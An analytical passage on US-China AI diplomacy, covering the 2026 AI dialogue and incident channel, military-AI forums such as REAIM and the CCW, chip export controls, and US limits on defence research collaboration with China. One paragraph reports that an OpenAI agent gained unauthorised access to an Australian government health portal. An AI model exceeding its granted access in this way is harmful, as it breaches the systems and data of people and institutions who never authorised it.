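Each government published its own list of results after the summit. The American wording in the table comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs document *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which matches the State Council's text.

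| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, still to be set up | Agreed, still to be set up |
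| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The differences between the two governments' accounts are small but informative. An October session would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. American summaries have overstated Chinese commitments before. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its existing rare-earth controls, but China kept the licence requirements of April 2025. It is therefore safest to treat a point as agreed only if both governments published it.

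Those points are an exchange of views and a promise to create a channel. Neither side agreed to limit its models, share test results or change its chip controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted to keep it that way, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

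Beijing was more enthusiastic. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported its endorsement two days after China published its list. China's list also includes a separate agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could be more useful than the AI channel in a confrontation at sea or in the air, because the officers involved would already know whom to call.

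### What the incident channel would need

Some commentators compare an incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Setting up a telephone line is easier than agreeing on which events to report, which the two governments have to do first. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they have not explained what would trigger the channel or what a notification would contain.

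A government also has to learn about an incident before it can report one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, US officials could warn China promptly only if the developer had noticed and told them. They would then have to decide how much to reveal, because a useful warning might have to describe the flaw that the model exploited, and the recipient could use that description to attack others.

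A hotline helps only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call, and his Chinese counterpart declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, which is a sensible response to that record.

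In June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum to set up the original hotline. It specified the equipment, the cable route and the backup radio link, and the line was working ten weeks later. By contrast, on 17 November 2026, nearly eight weeks after the Washington summit, public statements still did not identify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither government has since announced that the channel is open. It may exist without an announcement, but there is no public evidence that anyone has tested or used it.

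### Shenzhen and the missing November session

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two countries share methods for testing advanced models and to include direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming presidential meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but did not say whether the meeting itself would count as the promised November exchange.

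Trump and Xi met on 19 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a date, list of participants or summary for a separate session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have held one without announcing it, the governments may have counted the presidents' own conversation as one, or they may have missed their deadline. The public record confirms only that the presidents talked about AI and that Bessent travelled with Trump.

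Most of the several claims about AI from the presidents' conversation came from one side only. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced in its written account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), that the two sides would draw up an action plan for their relationship. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account, called for keeping AI always under human control, and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them.

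In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement "in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human.

Both countries' warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor could not react in time. The broader version would seem to forbid such automatic fire. The narrower version would permit it, and would also let a swarm of drones choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the attack.

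Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Xi may well have agreed to the general idea, which goes only a little beyond what he endorsed in Lima. But without a text, a Chinese officer would not know what his government had promised, and American officials could not show that he had broken that promise.

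| Commitment | Who recorded it | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Written |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Both governments | Written |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | Both governments announced work on it | Written promise to negotiate |
| AI always under human control (November 2026) | China | Written, as a principle |
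| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump | Oral, no details |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent | Oral, in two versions |

Trump's other remarks that week make a broad unwritten agreement less likely. On the day of the meeting, he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They have another chance to put an agreement in writing at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. It would be their fourth meeting of 2026, a frequency Bessent called historic, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

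### Controls as a grievance

Xi raised the export controls at Woodside, his diplomats raised them in Geneva, and the Commerce Ministry protested against the remote-access rule. These complaints take up time, and they let Chinese officials respond to American questions about safety by raising chip restrictions. They may also strengthen officials in Beijing who suspect that safety talks are another way to slow China down.

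Yet China attended all of these meetings. Xi had three days after the remote-access rule to cancel or downgrade the Shenzhen summit, and he did neither. Withdrawing would have been hard, because he was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week and wanted a success. But China also attended the low-level Geneva meeting in May 2024, which it could have postponed with little embarrassment.

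American export controls have even created some contact between the two governments. In August 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo went to Beijing and set up regular exchanges on how the United States enforces the controls. Officials first met the next day, to explain the rules rather than negotiate them.

It is harder to tell how much more China would have agreed to without the export controls. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University gave a broader reason for modest results. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it difficult for them to act together. That competition would exist even if Nvidia could sell all its products to China.

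### Controls as something to trade

Washington could offer China better chips in return for cooperation on AI safety. The Biden administration refused to make this trade in Geneva. The Trump administration has put Bessent in charge of the AI dialogue, and he also negotiates over chips and rare earths, so a trade would be much easier to arrange. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to Roytburg.

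So far there is no public sign of such a deal. China agreed to the dialogue in September without getting looser export controls, and Washington tightened them two months later. The exchanges of 2025 concerned chips, tariffs and minerals, which each government could measure and withhold. There is no obvious way to decide how large a concession a promise to discuss model testing should earn.

Having the same officials handle both subjects also creates a risk that China could stop answering incident alerts during a trade dispute, much as it stopped military talks over Taiwan. CBS News reported on the AI channel and the crisis-communication work together. The value of both depends on the two governments keeping them open when relations are worst. The 1963 hotline was useful partly because neither side used it as a reward.

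The hope of good talks can also delay a restriction. BIS finally listed Megaspeed four days after the Shenzhen meeting. The timing fits Trump's suggestion that Lutnick had been avoiding a clash with China, although Huang's resignation that month had also drawn attention to the case.

### Who attends and what they can share

The best evidence that a restriction blocked a meeting comes from sanctions unrelated to chips. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu, a Chinese general, for buying Russian weapons. Li became defence minister in March 2023. The Pentagon invited him to meet Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, in Singapore that June and said the sanctions did not legally prevent the meeting, but Beijing refused and told Washington to remove the obstacles first. Xi dismissed Li in October, and Austin met his successor the following May. The wider dispute over Taiwan may have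 contributed to Beijing's refusal, but the sanctions at least gave Beijing a formal reason.

Export controls could also limit what experts discuss. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States, though published research is exempt. When the Commerce Department briefly required a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, a company would have needed one to let a Chinese specialist test them. Such a requirement would seriously hinder the exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed. No official has publicly blamed such a rule for holding back a session, but the dialogue has barely begun, so the problem may not have come up yet.

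US-China cooperation on nuclear security offers a precedent for talks on AI. In the 1990s, American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese institutes on safeguarding nuclear material and monitoring arms agreements. The United States put the main Chinese weapons laboratory on the Entity List in 1997, but exchanges continued into 1998. They ended after a congressional inquiry accused China of stealing American weapon designs. Fear of espionage damaged the dialogue more than the export listing did.

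### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars, retired officials and company scientists have held their own talks throughout, and they can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, in which former officials discussed human control of weapons and which targets AI systems should never attack. The participants later produced a shared glossary of AI terms, a modest but practical step because the two governments do not agree on terminology. The Financial Times reported that scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023, with both governments' knowledge.

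Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior scientists from China and the West. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where the scientists proposed limits that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. A year later BIS put the academy on the Entity List, which restricts supplies to it but not conversation with its staff. The series continued, with a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025.

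Company lawyers do not always rely on that distinction. After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, American companies held back from technical discussions in international standards bodies where Huawei was present, because they feared that speaking might count as an illegal transfer. BIS wrote an exception for these discussions in 2020 and extended it to other listed organisations in 2022. This is the clearest case of an export listing discouraging technical talks, and an AI company might well be as cautious about a safety workshop.

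There is less evidence about visas. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion. The first four meetings of the International Dialogues took place in Britain, China and Italy, which avoided American visa rules, but the organizers may have chosen them for other reasons. The Chinese government has also discouraged its leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States, so they might not come even if visas were easy to get.

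## Multilateral talks on military AI

The United States and China also discuss military AI in larger forums, where many other governments want them to accept some rules. If the chip controls had damaged this work, China would probably have complained about them there or signed fewer documents after each new restriction, but there is little sign that it did either. The two countries dispute the controls much more openly in civilian talks on AI, where China accuses Washington of keeping other countries from developing the technology.

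### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in The Hague in February 2023. At each summit, the host publishes a legally non-binding document and invites governments to endorse it.

China endorsed the "Call to Action" from the first REAIM summit four months after the first major US chip rules, a few weeks after the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, and twelve days after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 states that agreed to the text, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* describes the text as modest and mentions complaints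 that it did not address AI-guided drones.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". It stressed human control, risk assessments and safeguards against using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*. The United States endorsed it, while China and about 30 other countries did not. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said afterwards, without blaming the chip rules, that China had sent a delegation to explain its principles and remained open to working with others.

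In February 2026 neither country endorsed the "Pathways to Action" from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China | US chip policy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | First major controls, four months old |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No | Rules tightened eleven months earlier |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No | H200 sales to China reviewed case by case since January |

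China signed when the controls were newest, refused after Washington had tightened them, and refused again after Washington had begun to loosen them. The refusal in Seoul fits the idea that the controls made China less willing to sign, but the other two decisions fit it poorly. Three summits are too few to settle the question, especially since each document was more specific than the last.

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that only 35 of the 85 countries present in A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. Several attendees told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The declaration included 20 principles, among them human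 responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command.

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, links the transatlantic tension to fears that the United States might annex Greenland. It also mentions worsening relations between Washington and Beijing, and a delay of several months that made the process lose momentum. The chip controls are part of those worsening relations, but RSIS does not single them out, and they can hardly explain why the United States refused to sign. The Trump administration had also declined to sign the declaration of a civilian AI summit in Paris a year earlier.

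Support grew somewhat after the summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsements later in February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, just over half of the countries that attended. The list includes Japan, South Korea and most of the larger European countries, US allies that departed from Washington's position.

Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the underlying problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" and cited the speed of Russian and Chinese development. Each government would gain if all of them restrained their military AI, but none wants to do so while its adversaries go ahead. Chip controls may worsen the dilemma if China takes them as proof that the United States wants a decisive lead, or ease it if they slow the competition. REAIM's record is not detailed enough to show either effect.

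### The American declaration

On the last day of the 2023 summit, the United States introduced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The European Leadership Network, a group of former officials and experts, thinks this probably surprised the hosts. Governments that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of high-risk uses, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

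Both documents appeared at the same summit, while the same chip controls were in force, but China accepted only the Dutch and Korean one. The most obvious difference is that the United States wrote the other and was recruiting supporters for it. The American text was also more specific, which may have mattered as much. At the summit, China recommended working through the United Nations, where it has more support and the United States cannot set the terms alone.

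The first version of the declaration included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed it before opening the text for endorsement in November 2023. Biden and Xi agreed on much the same principle in Lima a year later, but neither country has since supported a wider version. RSIS notes that A Coruña's document omits a recommendation from REAIM's own expert commission for a binding agreement on the subject. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. Britain and France can buy American chips almost freely but, like China, did not support the resolution, so possession of nuclear weapons explains these votes far better than chip policy does.

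### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

The most formal talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Since 2014 the members have discussed whether to add a protocol on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

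CCW members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. If 127 governments want to start negotiating a treaty and one refuses, the chair has to keep changing the proposal until that government accepts it. This veto keeps the major military powers in the talks, because none of them risks being outvoted.

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and agreed on a report in early September. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the results the following week, according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. They also agreed that people must exercise control and judgement so that the use of such weapons complies with the laws of war, and listed measures to reduce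 risks and hold people accountable. These points are not legally binding. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

For the next stage, Austria and South Africa asked for treaty negotiations. Russia said the existing laws of war were enough and the expert group should remain a place for discussion. The United States asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. India warned that rules should not hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. India's warning was the closest these delegations came to the argument over access to AI, but it was about a future weapons treaty and did not mention American chip rules.

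The Review Conference, which the members hold about every five years, opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with other reports.

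| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify existing law and strengthen its application |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
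| By 3:30 a.m. on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and the members will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Any member could block that decision too. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that others could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, under which the experts drafted only "elements" of an instrument, but it falls well short of what most members wanted.

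Russia did most of the blocking in the final hours. Løvold reports that the Russian delegation objected to the word "negotiate" and said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Both governments want freedom to develop these weapons, which was reason enough for their positions even without the chip dispute.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW. Governments did this when CCW talks on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions stalled, and agreed on bans in 1997 and 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty could put political pressure on the countries that make most autonomous weapons, but it would not bind those countries.

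### China's position on autonomous weapons

China takes a middle position that commits it to very little. In October 2025 its delegation told a General Assembly committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The delegation said states should first agree on how to describe the weapons and what the rules would cover. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW a month later, supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns" and calls for decisions by consensus.

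The experts' agreement in September 2026 met part of China's condition because it described the weapons. But the Chinese delegate then asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, rather than for negotiations to begin. Under the consensus rule, that mandate needed the agreement of Russia and the United States. China could therefore say it favoured a treaty in principle while others took the blame for blocking it.

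China has also defined autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper it proposed five characteristics, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A drone that chose its own targets would not qualify if an operator could call it back. China could support a ban based on that definition and still build most of the autonomous weapons that armies want. In December 2023 it abstained on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported.

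Neither the 2025 statement nor the working paper mentions chip controls. In its opening statement at the September 2026 meeting, which dealt with geopolitical tension and the spread of military AI, China did not complain about the controls either, according to the United Nations transcript. These omissions are meaningful because Chinese diplomats did complain about the controls in the Geneva talks with the United States.

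China's suspicion of American aims in military AI also predates the controls. In December 2021, ten months before the first major chip rules, its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, told the previous CCW Review Conference that China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", the South China Morning Post reported. The controls may have deepened this suspicion, but their effect on China's interest in a treaty is hard to predict. A country behind in computing power might refuse limits until it catches up, or might welcome limits on the leader.

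In July 2026 the head of the UN's disarmament research institute urged the US and China to hold a pragmatic dialogue on AI warfare (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*).

### Technology barriers in civilian talks

China has been much more direct about export controls in forums on trade, development and civilian AI, where its campaign against them also began before the chip rules. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology that urged governments not to keep restrictions that conflicted with their treaty obligations. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, seeing it as an attack on arrangements such as Wassenaar.

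Xi extended the argument to AI on 18 October 2023, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in his Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Much of the text concerns safety, privacy and human control, but in it China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies". China also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for American sanctions.

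BIS had tightened the chip rules only the day before. Officials could not have drafted the whole initiative in a day, so the new rules did not cause it. The clause on supply chains is most likely a response to the October 2022 controls.

China used softer language when it needed American support. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity. The resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" but did not mention monopolies or coercion. The United States supported it, and China had backed an American resolution on safe AI four months earlier. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, then argued that American technology restrictions were inconsistent with the resolution and would divide the world's standards and rules for AI. The United States evidently did not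 see its support as a promise to change its export rules.

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, restricting both to non-military uses. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, participants repeatedly discussed unequal access to AI between countries and the need for poorer countries to develop and govern the technology as well as use it.

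The United States opposed the panel for reasons unrelated to chips. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

China has meanwhile promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and governments agreed to set it up in 2026. In his speech, Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a chip shortage among the obstacles to AI development. Three days earlier, the White House had promised in an AI plan to enforce chip controls more strictly and work to counter Chinese influence in international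 bodies.

### Did the controls help to create rival institutions?

The controls influenced what China says in these forums. Chinese leaders put the complaint about barriers into their main document on AI governance, and Li mentioned chips when he proposed the new organisation. The controls also gave China an argument that could appeal to other governments. Washington had abandoned the Diffusion Rule by the time Li spoke, but a government whose chip imports the rule would have capped could easily believe his warning.

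The controls are less likely to have led China to create the new organisation. China had already opened a development bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, in 2016, and had held its own annual conference on internet governance since 2014. It also had other reasons to feel excluded from AI governance. The G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for AI developers without it in 2023, and the United States left it out of a network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. Without the controls, China would probably still have built a rival body, but it would have had a weaker case to put to possible members.

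American policy towards the UN may have helped China more than the chip rules did. A country that wants a say in AI governance has little reason to choose an American alternative if Washington says international bodies should have little role. This could change if the United States offered cheap access to its technology, as it has begun to do through its AI export programmes.

The dispute over developing countries' access also has older and larger causes than the controls. Most of these countries lack the money, electricity and trained staff to run large data centres. Until November 2026, most could buy advanced American chips without a licence. For a university in Senegal, the price of an Nvidia server is a more serious barrier than American law. The new licence requirements make the controls a direct problem for Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil.

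China's worldwide rare-earth controls of October 2025 weaken its argument against disrupting supply chains. China also has few chips to offer other countries, because Huawei is keeping its AI processors in China. It can give developing countries training and freely downloadable models, but many would still need American chips to run the models.

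## Defence research and scientific exchange

The Pentagon pays American universities for some of the early research behind future weapons, and Chinese scientists take part in it as students, employees and co-authors. American law limits what those scientists may see, who may enter the country and which projects may receive government money. The chip rules are only a small part of these limits. Most are older than those rules, and many come from Congress, the State Department or the Pentagon rather than BIS.

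### When showing someone a document is an export

A laboratory can export technology without sending anything abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) define a "deemed export" as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. A professor who shows a Chinese student the unpublished design of a controlled sensor has therefore exported the design to China. The definition does not cover compiled software, so the student may be allowed to run a program even if she is not allowed to read its source code. Permanent US residents are exempt.

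A release can be informal. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, lists laboratory notes, user manuals and meetings as examples. It also warns that letting a foreign colleague use certain equipment can count as a release if doing so reveals enough about how the equipment works.

Most academic work is exempt because the Bureau of Industry and Security does not require licences for "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. President Reagan adopted this principle in 1985, after a dispute over Soviet access to American science. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* advises staff that most of the university's research involves no deemed exports. But the exemption covers the results of research and not all of its inputs, so a company's confidential data stays under control even if the scientists who use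 it plan to publish. A research group can also lose the exemption by letting a sponsor decide whether its results may be published.

The chip controls barely changed these rules. When BIS rewrote the controls in October 2023, it exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements for advanced chips and chipmaking machines. American chip companies employ many Chinese engineers, and requiring a licence for each of them would have slowed the companies that Washington wanted to keep ahead. Some older controls on chip technology still apply to these engineers.

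### Listed universities and refused visas

Seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defence industry are known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". They include Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. BIS had put all seven on the Entity List by the end of 2020, almost two years before the first major chip rules. An American scientist needs a licence to send any of them even an ordinary circuit board. But the export regulations do not cover published information, so the same scientist can legally write a paper with a Harbin professor.

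Section 1286 of the defence act for fiscal 2019 requires the Pentagon to keep a separate list of foreign institutions that it considers likely to misappropriate American research. The current version, published on 23 July 2026 according to MeriTalk, has 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), includes the Seven Sons, dozens of military academies, and large general universities such as Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the University of Science and Technology of China. It does not include Tsinghua University as a whole, but it does include the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, which runs the unofficial dialogue on military AI with Brookings.

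Proclamation 10043, a visa restriction that Trump issued in May 2020 and Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from the United States if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports military-civil fusion. The State Department has not published its list of these institutions. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 graduate students a year, or 16% to 27% of the Chinese students who would otherwise start American graduate programmes in science and engineering.

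Student visas have also become part of the trade talks. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later Trump presented their continued access to American universities as part of his trade agreement with Beijing.

### One laboratory under several rules

Suppose an American professor wants Air Force money to study how a group of drones can navigate without satellite signals. Her team includes a Chinese doctoral student who earned his first degree at Zhejiang University, which is not on the Section 1286 list. The professor has also written papers with a scientist at the Harbin Institute of Technology.

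The Department of War's decision matrix for research proposals (2026) bars the department from funding fundamental research that a university conducts with an organisation on any of 13 government lists, including the Section 1286 list and the Entity List. It also bars the use of those organisations' equipment. If the professor proposing the research has published with someone at a listed institution within the past five years, officials must require steps to reduce the risk, but they should not reject the proposal for that reason.

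| Event | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The student applies for a visa | Proclamation 10043 | Approval possible; a Harbin degree would probably lead to refusal |
| He works on the group's own source code, which it will publish | Fundamental research exemption | No licence |
| A company lends the group confidential data on a controlled sensor | Deemed export rule | Licence needed before he sees it |
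| The proposal names Harbin as a partner | Pentagon funding ban | No money, unless a senior official grants a waiver |
| The professor wrote a paper with Harbin three years ago | Pentagon decision matrix | Money possible, with conditions |
| She posts the Harbin scientist a circuit board | Entity List | Licence needed |
| They write a new paper with no Pentagon money | No direct ban | Legal, but it adds conditions to her next proposal |

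A degree from Harbin could disqualify a student from getting a visa, but the Pentagon's matrix does not count undergraduate or graduate study as an "affiliation". The Pentagon also concentrates its checks on "covered individuals", the senior people essential to a project, who usually do not include doctoral students.

Officials decide case by case what conditions to place on a proposal that involves a past joint paper. A professor who can't predict those conditions may drop the Harbin collaboration before she applies, even though the law allows it. The Pentagon gives her some reason to do so by warning, in the introduction to its Section 1286 list, that working with a person from a listed institution may hurt a researcher's chances of federal funding.

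Under the matrix, the Pentagon has also used the Entity List since January 2026 to decide which research partners it will fund. BIS can now end a Pentagon-funded collaboration by listing one of the partners, even if the two sides exchange only ideas.

### What Congress has passed

Congress has tightened the funding rules through its annual defence acts. The fiscal 2025 act barred Pentagon money for fundamental research if a researcher received support from an institution on the Section 1286 list, according to a letter to Congress from APLU and AAU, two associations of American universities. Section 215 of the fiscal 2026 act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025 according to Holland & Knight (2025), went further by barring research in collaboration with listed institutions. That ban applied only to that year's money, while the Pentagon's own policy, which covers the other 12 lists, has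 no such time limit.

The House had also wanted the SAFE Research Act, which would have covered every federal research agency. The University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025) describes a ban on supporting researchers who collaborated with "foreign adversaries", with collaboration defined so widely that it included conferences and study-abroad programmes. The bill would have counted contacts from the previous five years, including those that were legal at the time. The American Institute of Physics reported that the American Physical Society and university groups opposed it. More than 750 scholars also opposed it in a letter that the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credits with helping to defeat it. Congress left the bill out of the final NDAA.

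According to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, the same act required the Pentagon to establish at least one institute for national security AI at a university. The act also required an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Senator Jim Banks have since introduced a successor, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act. It would stop every federal agency from funding collaborations with organisations on existing government lists. By that description it is narrower than the SAFE Research Act, because it depends on how scientists use a grant rather than on whom they met in the past five years. Moolenaar was still asking Congress to pass it in October 2026.

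The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would keep the Pentagon's restrictions in place. One section would extend the limit on collaboration, and another would write the Pentagon's research security programme into law. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) had sections with the same titles in June, so both provisions will probably survive.

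### Pentagon-funded papers with Chinese co-authors

Much of the pressure for these rules came from an investigation by Moolenaar's House Select Committee on China. Its report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025, identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had partners in China. More than 700 involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. The subjects included hypersonic flight, quantum sensing, semiconductors and AI.

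The committee's numbers vary from one document to another.

| Source | Papers with Chinese partners | Defence-linked papers | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee report, September 2025 | About 1,400 | Over 700 | Over 300 |
| Committee press release, September 2025 | Over 1,400 | About 800 | Over $2.5 billion in value |
| News report on the investigation | 1,400 | More than half | About 700, worth over $2.5 billion |
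| Moolenaar, July 2026 | About 2,400 | More than half | Not given |

The press release is the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), and the news report is from Marine Corps Times. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) attributes the figure of 2,400 to the same investigation but does not explain the increase. In every version, at least half of the papers had a defence-linked partner, which is the more important finding.

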